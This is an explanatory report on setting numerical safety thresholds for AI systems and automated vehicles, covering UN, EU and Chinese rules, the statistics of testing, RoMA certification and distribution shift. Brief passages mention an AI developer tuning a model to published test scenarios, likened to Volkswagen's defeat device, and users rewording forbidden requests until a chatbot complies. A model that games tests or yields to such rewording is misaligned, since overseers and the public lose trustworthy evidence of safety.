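Whether a system passes can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose drivers in a city have ten serious crashes per 10 million km overall, but six if the analyst leaves out drunk, tired or distracted drivers. A system with eight is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful one. Under the proposed text, makers should select, process and interpret data on human drivers appropriately, but an assessor would still have to decide whether leaving out tired drivers was appropriate.

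Like ASTM's risk ratio for drones, an overall comparison depends on the mix of conditions. A system that beats careful drivers on dry roads but does worse on wet ones could pass in a dry city and fail in a rainy one. If a rule required the system to match careful drivers on wet roads separately, it would fail in both cities.

The guidance is still changing. The UNECE working party on automated vehicles adopted a version in September 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a revision dated 13 November. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide whose compiler used language models and checked the list with experts in China, reports that the revision adds an explanation of "real-time" driving that lets a system combine sensor data with maps, and deletes another explanation. Neither change adds a pass mark, and the guidance is not binding. The World Forum would formally adopt it only after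 the working party has reviewed it in January 2027. Six national governments and the European Union have also asked for a mandate to amend the rules themselves, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### Default numbers in European law

The EU began to combine numerical tests with safety arguments in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. The Commission says it did this because these systems are so complex that performance requirements and tests need support from the maker's own documentation.

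Some of the numbers are stricter than those in Regulation 157. The table shows the time to collision above which a vehicle must avoid hitting another vehicle that cuts in. A lower number is stricter because the vehicle must handle a closer cut-in.

| Closing speed (km/h) | Regulation 157 (s) | EU rule, passengers seated and belted (s) | EU rule, passengers standing or unbelted (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
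| 10 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.90 |
| 60 | 1.74 | 1.64 | 3.63 |

The EU allows 0.25 seconds for the delay before full braking, compared with 0.35 in Regulation 157. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, a vehicle gets 1.7 m closer in the extra tenth of a second. The limits for vehicles carrying standing passengers are looser because the rule assumes gentler braking, at 2.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². A driverless bus is therefore allowed to hit a car in some situations where a driverless taxi would have to avoid it.

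These limits apply "independently of environmental conditions", so a maker can't excuse a crash by pointing to rain or glare. Under separate limits for people crossing the road, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in clear view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

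A maker may depart from the listed values, however, if it documents its own metrics and assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk and supports them with data from vehicles in service. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The listed values are therefore defaults, and the basic requirement is again a comparison with human driving.

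The regulation also contains an indicative fatality rate, but only in a footnote. The maker has to define its own acceptance criteria, and according to the footnote, an overall limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (one death in 10 million hours) "could be considered". The maker may use another metric if it can justify it.

A limit on deaths per hour favours slow vehicles. At this rate, a shuttle averaging 20 km/h would be allowed one death per 200 million km, while a coach averaging 80 km/h would be allowed one per 800 million km. The limit would also be hard to check after approval. The EU's small-series scheme allows up to 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would cover about 5.5 million hours a year. A type that exactly met the limit would have a 58% chance of causing no deaths that year, and a type twice as dangerous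 would have a 33% chance.

In March 2026, the European Commission added more detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits the car to 30 km/h and requires it to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path. Some test instructions are very precise. One requires the tester to place an object on a ramp within a metre of the point where the slope becomes constant.

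The rules leave the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority, though. The maker specifies the test object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. This definition is circular, since a system that can't detect a toddler could in principle be tested with a larger object. One authority could still reject such a system because the ban on collisions covers all road users, but another might accept it.

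### More numbers for the easier task

China's standard GB 44721-2026 has the same general benchmark as the UN rules and adds detail. It applies to Level 3 systems, which drive under limited conditions but need a person ready to take over, and to Level 4 systems, which need no driver within the conditions they are designed for. China published the standard on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported the release of the final text on 1 September.

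Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, which relies on a machine translation of the draft, found longer and far more detailed requirements for Level 3 than for Level 4, although no person is there to take over when a Level 4 system gets into difficulty. The draft contained few numerical criteria, and most applied to Level 3. These included lane-keeping requirements derived from Regulation 157 and speed limits tied to how well the vehicle can perceive and brake.

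One likely reason is that the Level 3 appendix covered motorways and urban expressways, where regulators could reuse numbers from Regulation 157. No comparable numbers exist for a busy junction with cyclists, delivery vans and a police officer directing traffic. The draft had the most pass marks where regulators knew how to write them, rather than where a person would be least available to step in after a failure.

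A speed limit tied to detection range is especially useful for a system that degrades. Suppose a vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. If it can detect obstacles 100 m ahead, it can stop within that distance from about 105 km/h. If fog or a dirty lens reduces the range to 50 m, the highest safe speed is 72 km/h. A rule that used the current range would slow the vehicle down as its sensors got worse. But the vehicle would have to measure that range correctly, and a model that no longer recognises some objects may overestimate it.

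SESEC says the final standard involves three kinds of check: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of the safety documents, and confirmatory tests by a third party. The tests combine simulation, track driving and road driving. China's industry ministry says the standard is more detailed than the UN rules for both levels and has a unified system of test scenarios, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Eighteen vehicle makers were among the main drafters. They know the technology well but also have an interest in limits their own vehicles can meet.

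China may soon add a test of whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. The government opened a consultation on a mandatory standard for this test in September 2026, according to the *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* guide. A draft road safety law would require a vehicle to pass such a test before its maker could produce or import it. Many traffic rules are easier to turn into pass marks than "careful" driving is. For example, a tester can measure whether a car stopped at a red light, whatever software the car uses.

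### Aircraft, high-risk AI and general-purpose models

Aviation is extending its existing approach to cover machine learning. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have drafted ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for AI in aircraft and air traffic systems. Like DO-178C, it doesn't prescribe one accuracy level for every use. Its first version covers only models trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) whose weights stay fixed in use.

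If the weights are frozen, the aircraft flies with the same model that the assessor examined. The model's performance could still fall if its inputs changed, for example when an airport replaced its runway lights.

The EU AI Act covers a much wider range of products, from medical software to tools that rank job applicants. Three of its articles deal with minimum performance for "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Article 9 requires risk management and testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale.

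Article 9 comes close to requiring a pass mark, but the provider chooses it. Suppose a hiring tool agrees with expert recruiters on 90% of applications when it goes on sale, but on 84% two years later because applicants have started to write differently. Article 15 requires the provider to state the tool's accuracy in its instructions, so a buyer can see the 90% figure. The Act doesn't say how far accuracy may fall before performance is no longer "consistent", and the FDA didn't define that word for glucose monitors either.

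The Act relies on harmonised standards for technical detail. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A single accuracy threshold would make little sense for all high-risk systems, since a 5% error rate means something different when reading cancer scans than when marking exams. Standards for particular uses could set thresholds, as FDA did for glucose monitors. Without them, each provider has to decide what "appropriate" means. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so authorities have not yet had to test those decisions.

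Developers of the most capable general-purpose models publish thresholds, but most of these are for dangerous capabilities. A developer might test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and add safeguards if it could. A model that makes mistakes in half of its ordinary tasks can stay below every such threshold, so a hospital or bank learns little from these thresholds about whether the model will do a job reliably.

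### The dispute over objective pass marks

Supporters of open-ended rules can point to the number of situations a vehicle may face. The EU's 2022 regulation gives examples of 26 events involving other road users, animals and objects, such as a car braking ahead or a cyclist crossing outside a crosswalk. If each can happen in dry weather, rain or snow, by day or night, and with or without fog, there are 312 combinations. If two of the events happen at once, there are 3,900. Each combination can also occur at many speeds and distances, so a regulator can write pass marks for only a small share of the situations on the road.

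Fixed rules can also assume a particular design. Regulation 157 requires a minimum detection range, which suits a system with a separate component for detecting objects. Some newer vehicles use "end-to-end" driving, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing an action. Such a model might brake correctly without producing a list of detected objects. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether these systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its paper raises concerns about limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of a crash.

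However, these concerns also weaken the argument for relying on a safety case. If nobody can explain why the model brakes, the maker has less evidence for claims about how it works and must rely more on measured results. A limit on outcomes, such as a minimum share of crossing cyclists that the vehicle must avoid, would apply equally well to either design.

Another argument against fixed tests is that makers can tune their products to pass them. In 2015, it became public that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could get a similar result without intending to cheat, by training a model heavily on the published test scenarios. The model might then avoid the standard test dummy every time but fail to detect a person carrying a large box.

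The main argument for objective limits is that vague rules give assessors too much discretion. Sidley notes that the Chinese draft repeatedly uses words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "sufficient" without defining them. Two honest assessors could disagree about the same safety case. This matters more for Regulation 185 because countries under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. A maker could apply to the most lenient authority and then sell the vehicle in other countries that apply the regulation.

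Discretion also makes products hard to compare. If one robotaxi maker counts serious crashes per kilometre and another counts failures per simulated encounter, a city can't tell from their safety cases which taxi is safer. It may also be impossible to say when a system has degraded too far. A vehicle whose failure rate has doubled since approval might still pose no "unreasonable" risk, if the original safety case had enough margin. Without a numerical limit, the maker and the authority would have to argue each time about whether the decline is acceptable.

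US regulators have a legal reason to want numerical requirements, because their vehicle standards must be objective and makers certify their own vehicles. Sidley reports that NHTSA's administrator wants "truly objective performance requirements" for automated vehicles, but the agency has not yet written them. In July 2026 it began seeking comments on new voluntary guidance, with proposed topics including safety cases and safety management systems. Comments are due to close on 31 July 2027. The United States currently has neither a binding safety-case requirement nor a national pass mark for automated driving.

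The two approaches are easier to combine if regulators separate the requirement from the test. The objection about tuning applies to tests the maker can predict, but a regulator can publish a threshold without publishing every test. For example, it could require a vehicle to avoid at least 99.9% of crossing cyclists within a stated range of speeds, distances and light levels, and draw the test cases at random from that range. The EU's valet parking rules already let the authority demand extra scenarios. A safety case would still have to cover situations outside the stated range.

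Such a threshold would set a minimum for common, well-understood dangers, and an assessor could apply it again after an update or several years of use. It would also give the maker a fixed target before testing starts. Showing that a system meets it would take a lot of evidence, because a short series of tests would usually miss failures this rare, as with the cut-in tests under Regulation 157.

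## How much testing does a numerical limit need?

A tester needs 2,995 independent encounters without a collision to be 95% confident that a driverless vehicle avoids at least 99.9% of crossing cyclists. This number comes from a calculation called the zero-failure rule.

### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the highest failure probability that the requirement allows. A system that fails exactly this often gets through one test with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks n so that such a system would pass with probability a, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

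(1 − p)ⁿ = a, so n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

A system worse than the limit would be even less likely to pass. For small p, the answer is close to 3/p.

| Highest failure probability allowed | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3.0 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

Allowing one failure raises the required number of tests by about 58%. A bad system can then pass with either no failures or exactly one. The probability of exactly one failure is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and n has to grow until the two probabilities add up to 0.05.

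Before testing starts, the tester has to decide how many failures to allow. If they plan 299 tests with no failures allowed, but extend the series to 473 when they see one, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The rule protects the public better than it protects the maker, because it often rejects systems that meet the limit. A system that fails 0.5% of the time has half the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. Even a system with a 0.1% failure rate would be rejected about a quarter of the time.

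### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to complete them.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument for flight software. They considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten. They also said that a system whose failure probability changes during a mission needs even more testing, because the tester has to estimate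 it separately for each point in the mission. This applies to any AI system that gets worse the longer it runs.

They also checked whether debugging could shorten the wait. A reliability growth model predicts the failure rate of later versions from how it has fallen as engineers fixed bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

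Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why testing and repair bring diminishing returns. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so fixing the rarer ones that remain helps less. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Retraining an AI model carries the same risk because it changes weights that the model also uses for other inputs.

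The numbers are smaller for road deaths, but still large. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that an automated vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports this figure and another from the same study, that a vehicle 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show it. About 43 people would die during those miles. A thousand test cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take five and a half years to cover 275 million miles and a century to cover 5 billion.

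Testing takes less time for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system with one input a day to their target would take 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. An AI system that approves one shipment a day could in principle be tested this way, but the tester would need millions of realistic, independent cases with known correct answers.

### Adding evidence from before the test

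Bayesian statistics can include what the assessor knew before testing began, which the zero-failure rule leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. The result is also easier to interpret, because 95% confidence then means a 95% probability that the system meets the limit, given the prior. Under the zero-failure rule, it means that a system at the limit would pass only 5% of the time.

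When a test produces no failures, though, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could defend a complete one. The conservative Bayesian inference used by Zhao and colleagues requires only the lowest failure rate that is physically possible and the assessor's confidence, θ, that the system already meets an engineering goal g, which is stricter than the limit p. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

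If there are no failures, the least favourable prior is simple. A system that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses the limit is only just over it, where testing is least likely to expose it. After n miles without a death, the probability that the vehicle meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the limit is the human death rate and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the evidence from driving has to multiply those odds by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

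The reduction in required driving comes almost entirely from the prior. An assessor who started with 95% confidence would need no driving. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so that result is weak evidence of safety by itself.

Under the classical rule, a single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, with 90% prior confidence, it raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least favourable prior assumes that a vehicle meeting the goal has one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate they consider possible. A death would be extremely unlikely for such a vehicle, so under this prior it is strong evidence that the vehicle does not meet the goal. The requirement is sensitive to the seemingly harmless choice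 of lowest rate, and would fall to about 0.9 billion miles if that rate were one death in 10¹² miles.

The method also assumes that the risk is the same in every mile and that miles are independent of each other. Most importantly, someone has to justify the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle and uses no machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Experience with similar systems could also support the prior confidence. A language model that acts without a verified backup also lacks a long record of similar models, so a prior confidence of 90% would be hard to defend.

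The same approach can carry evidence over to a new software version or city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor has no separate prior confidence that the new version meets the goal. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving the earlier miles partial weight.

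Another proposal is to gather the evidence during a gradual launch. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the operator expands in stages and uses the safe operation so far to predict safety for a limited period ahead. This limits the risk early on, but the system is still being tested on its first passengers and other road users.

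### Why repeated runs are not independent tests

AI developers can easily rerun a benchmark task, but the reruns are not independent tests. If a coding agent misinterprets a task once, it will probably do so again, so the second run adds little information.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Suppose a tester runs each task m times, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. The variance of the estimated failure rate is then larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor of

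1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 1,000/5.5, or 182, independent runs. If none of them fails, the zero-failure rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.6%, compared with about 0.3% if all 1,000 runs were independent.

Repeating the same 100 tasks more often hardly helps. With 100 runs per task, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to 198 independent ones, and further repeats can never raise that above 200, which is short of the 299 needed to show a failure rate below 1%. Running 299 different tasks once each would be enough, as long as the tasks represent those in actual use.

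These figures are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. The tester also can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so it has to come from earlier data. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to dependent runs. Its model adds a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed, and accounts for the assessor's confidence that the runs are dependent.

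Different tasks can also fail for the same reason. A hundred booking tasks on the same website might all fail because of one confusing menu, and a thousand cars with the same software might all misread the same temporary sign. Repeated runs are still the right way to measure pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed.

### A two-stage certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage process for certifying that an AI system meets a numerical limit. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations in which the system must meet it. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents. The developer then estimates the system's failure rate by statistical sampling, and the system passes if an upper bound on that rate is no higher than the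 limit.

The authority would publish the limit and the range of inputs before testing, and anyone could check the result by repeating the test. The provider would not choose its own pass mark, whereas it does under the EU AI Act.

The second stage uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA estimates how often small random changes to one input would make a model fail, and gRoMA averages this estimate over many inputs. Neither needs access to the model's weights, so an outside assessor could run them on a commercial product.

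### How RoMA works

Levy and Katz developed the method in *RoMA* (2021) for image classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list and give each label a confidence score. The method has five steps.

1. The tester takes an image and makes many randomly altered copies, usually 1,000. No value in a copy may change by more than a set amount.
2. The model classifies each copy, and the tester records the highest confidence that it gives to any wrong label.
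3. A statistical test, the Anderson-Darling test, checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they don't, the tester applies a formula called the Box-Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power to make them more symmetrical, and tests them again. If they still aren't normal, RoMA gives no result.
5. The tester calculates the mean and standard deviation, and uses the bell curve to estimate how often a score would exceed a chosen threshold, such as 60%.

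In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.60 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and roughly 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. RoMA therefore gives the model a robustness score of about 96% for this image.

That score leaves out many errors. A wrong label with more than 50% confidence beats every other label, and with a mean of 0.499 this happens for about half of the copies. RoMA counts only errors where the wrong label has more than 60% confidence. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. A system without this warning would also act on the errors that RoMA leaves out.

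RoMA uses the bell curve because counting failures takes too many samples. By the zero-failure rule, testing 1,000 copies without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The curve lets the tester estimate much lower rates from the same copies, but only by assuming that scores beyond those observed follow the same curve.

### Can the bell curve support a limit of 10⁻⁹?

If scores are normally distributed, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ requires a threshold about six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 scores is typically only a little over three above it, so the tester has no data near the threshold. Suppose one altered copy in 10,000 triggers a separate fault that makes the model confidently wrong. A sample of 1,000 would miss this fault 90% of the time, and its scores could look normal even though the true failure rate was 100,000 times the limit.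 Levy and Perl acknowledge that testers who sample randomly can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and certify an unsafe system.

The scores often aren't normally distributed. Levy and Katz tested a network on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and found normal distributions for fewer than 13% of them. With the transformation, RoMA gave a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. The average robustness leaves out the remaining cases. If these include the images on which the model behaves most erratically, the average will be too high.

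The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from failure rates much higher than 10⁻⁹. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact method that divides the whole input range into regions and finds the share in which the network fails. On six small artificial networks with failure rates between about 11% and 95%, RoMA's error was at most one percentage point. This is a good result for such rates, but one percentage point is ten million times 10⁻⁹.

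They also applied RoMA to five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks have only about 300 neurons each, but the exact method had not finished on any of them after 24 hours. RoMA gave robustness scores between 97.2% and 99.2% in under 16 minutes, but there were no exact results to check them against. The comparison therefore confirmed RoMA's accuracy only on the artificial networks. On the ACAS Xu networks it confirmed only RoMA's speed, although Levy and Perl's summary makes it sound as if it had confirmed accuracy there too.

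### From one image to a whole category

A certificate has to cover more than one image. gRoMA takes a sample of images from a category, such as "airplane", runs RoMA on each one that the model classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error. For n independent scores that must lie within a range of width r, the probability that their average is too high by t or more is at most

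exp(−2nt²/r²)

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tried this with 100 images from each CIFAR-10 category. Airplanes had the highest score, 99.91%, and cats and ships the lowest, 99.52%. But the margin of error was five percentage points, so even the airplane result only supports a failure rate below about 5.1%.

That margin is doubtful. Each score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so r is 1, and the formula only guarantees that the chance of the average being more than five points too high is at most 61%. The paper instead estimated the range from the spread of the scores, which brought the figure below 0.16% for every category. But Hoeffding's inequality only applies if no score can fall outside the range, and a very fragile image's score could fall outside the estimated one.

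gRoMA also skips the images that the model gets wrong before anyone alters them. This model's ordinary accuracy was 93.7%, so about 6% of images were already wrong and did not count against its robustness score of over 99%. An authority would have to set a separate limit for these errors.

### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their certificate with the camera system for automatic emergency braking. They set the limit at 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour and divide it among three causes: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Each cause contributes its failure probability multiplied by the share of time it is present.

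They give no figures for the shares, but suppose glare is present 10% of the time, scratches 1% and noise always. The authority could allow failure rates of 3 × 10⁻⁹ during glare, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with scratches and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ from noise. Weighted by how often each condition is present, these add up to 10⁻⁹. The authority could use this budget to see which cause needs the most work. However, a scratched lens scatters sunlight, so glare and scratches together may be far worse than either alone, and the budget would need a separate entry for the combination.

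Levy and Perl did not run the procedure on a braking system, and they leave a full empirical trial to future work. They point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the number. At 99% confidence, with scores between 0 and 1, a developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to support a limit of 10⁻⁹, even if the average score were perfect. At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule would require only 4.6 billion tests at the same confidence.

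The units don't match either, because the limit is per hour and RoMA estimates a probability per image. A camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if every error caused a failure, the limit per image would have to be around 10⁻¹⁴. But one error may do no harm while ten in a row might cause a crash, so the developer would also have to measure how errors cluster over time.

### Changes that are not random

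RoMA's result depends on how the tester alters the inputs. In their image experiments, Levy and Katz drew the changes uniformly at random, which looks like static. They mention scratches on a lens as an example of natural damage, but a scratch changes a connected line of pixels, and glare washes out a whole area. A model can cope well with static and still miss a pedestrian behind glare. The method allows other kinds of random change, so a tester could simulate scratches, but would then have to show that they match real ones.

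The method does not cover deliberate attacks. This is reasonable for a camera that nobody is trying to fool, but it is a serious gap for a chatbot because some users will reword a forbidden request until one version works. Even if only one wording in a million succeeds, a person searching for it may find it much sooner than random sampling would.

Scores from text models do not always follow a bell curve either. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of BERT, a small language model by current standards, that classified sentences as positive or negative. When they swapped words for similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they added typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. The estimated robustness was still within 0.2 percentage points of an exhaustive count, but these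 models failed on about 6% of the altered sentences, so the estimate did not depend on the far end of the curve.

If the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range of inputs, for example by testing word swaps instead of typing errors. This changes the requirement to suit the test. The developer would have a valid certificate for word swaps, but it wouldn't cover the typing errors that users still make. RoMA also needs a fixed list of labels with confidence scores, so it can't be applied directly to an agent that writes software or books travel.

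The first stage of the certificate doesn't depend on RoMA. An authority could set a limit of 0.1% and have an assessor draw 2,995 different images at random from the agreed range, alter each one once in a realistic way, and require the model to get all of them right. This test doesn't assume a bell curve, and it also counts ordinary errors. It would not support a limit anywhere near 10⁻⁹, and the result would hold only while the inputs in use resemble those in the test.

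## How can a minimum be set when inputs change?

A vision model might recognise objects correctly in 98% of images taken in clear weather, 92% in rain and 70% in night fog. The assessor's test images are 90% clear weather, 8% rain and 2% night fog. Overall accuracy in the test is 97.0%, so the model meets a requirement of 95%. The operator then uses it in a region with 60% clear weather, 25% rain and 15% night fog, and overall accuracy falls to 92.3%. The model now misses the requirement, although its accuracy in each kind of weather has not changed.

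The 95% applied to an average over one mix of weather. The table shows four other ways a regulator could write the requirement, each applied to the same model.

| Form of requirement | Example | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| A floor for each named condition | At least 90% correct in clear weather, in rain and in night fog | Fails, with 70% in night fog |
| A floor at each level of a measured disturbance | At least 80% correct in fog with 100 m visibility | Passes if accuracy at 100 m is 85% |
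| A worst-case floor | At least 95% correct for every mix of inputs within a set distance of the test mix | Fails at a distance of 0.30 |
| A floor on answered cases only | At least 95% of answers correct, and at least 80% of cases answered | Passes if the model declines to answer in night fog |

### Floors for named conditions and measured levels

A model that reaches 90% in every named condition also reaches 90% for any mix of them, so nobody has to predict how much fog there will be. That prediction matters when the requirement is a single average. If rain stays at 8% of the images, this model meets the 95% average requirement only until night fog makes up 9%.

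Sampling test images in their natural proportions is a poor way to check a separate minimum for each condition. Of 1,000 images in the original mix, only 20 show night fog. Even if the model got all 20 right, the lower 95% confidence bound would be 86%, so the tester could not conclude that the model reaches 90% in night fog. The tester needs a separate sample for each condition, and a large one where the model's accuracy is close to the minimum. If the model's true accuracy in rain is 92%, the tester needs about 1,300 rain images for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 90%.

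If a model must pass the test in every condition, adding conditions won't help a bad model pass, but it will make a good model more likely to fail. A model with an 80% chance of passing in each of three conditions passes all three only 51% of the time, assuming the results are independent.

Inputs can also change while the named condition stays the same. Suppose a model is 85% accurate on night-fog images with 100 m visibility and 55% accurate on those with 50 m visibility. If half of a region's night-fog images are of each kind, the model's average accuracy on them is 70%. In a region where 80% of them have 50 m visibility, the average is 61%.

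Setting a minimum for each level of visibility avoids this problem and gives the operating envelope a measurable limit. If the lowest level in the requirement is 100 m, a vehicle that measures 50 m can detect that it is outside the envelope and stop. Hodge and colleagues list rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated as one cause of distribution shift, and measuring visibility would detect it.

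This works only if the measurement captures what makes the task hard. At the same visibility, fog with oncoming headlights may be much harder to handle than fog without them. Many changes, such as a new type of vehicle or new slang in messages to a chatbot, also have no natural scale.

### Worst-case floors

A worst-case floor must hold for every distribution of inputs within a set distance of the test distribution. A common measure of this distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability between the two distributions. In the weather example, clear weather falls by 30 percentage points, rain rises by 17 and night fog rises by 13, so the distance is (0.30 + 0.17 + 0.13)/2, or 0.30. This is the share of inputs that would have to change to turn one mix into the other.

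*Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026), a paper on deciding when to stop renting and buy, gives the inequality that turns this distance into a guarantee. The average of any score can change by at most

total-variation distance × (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so accuracy can fall by at most 30 percentage points. The model scored 97.0% in the test, so its guaranteed accuracy is only 67%, while its actual accuracy in the new mix is 92.3%.

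The guarantee is so low because it allows for the worst case, in which the model was right about every image that disappeared and is wrong about every image that replaced it. In the example, the model was right about 98% of the clear-weather images that disappeared, and it is right about 92% of the extra rain images and 70% of the extra fog images. The actual loss is therefore 0.17 × 6 + 0.13 × 28, or 4.7 points.

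This form is almost useless as a general requirement at such distances. Even a model with a perfect test score would be guaranteed only 70% at a distance of 0.30, so no model could meet a 95% floor there. The model that scored 97.0% would be guaranteed 95% only up to a distance of about 0.02.

The guarantee improves if the assessor knows how accuracy varies. If accuracy is between 70% and 98% in every condition the model will meet, it can lose at most 0.30 × 28, or 8.4 points, which guarantees 88.6%. A mix of 60% clear weather, 8% rain and 32% night fog would give exactly this accuracy. But the assessor now has to assume that fog in use resembles fog in the test and that no other condition, such as snow, lowers accuracy more.

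The figure of 0.30 depends on a similar assumption, because it measures only the difference in the shares of three kinds of weather. If the fog is also thicker, or the cameras are different, the distance between the two full sets of images is larger than 0.30 and even 67% is not guaranteed. If the images within each kind of weather are alike, 67% is too pessimistic, because the 88.6% guarantee applies. Measuring the full distance is rarely practical, since hardly any camera image occurs twice.

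Tighter published bounds rely on further assumptions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that the error in use is at most

λ + opt + 4ε

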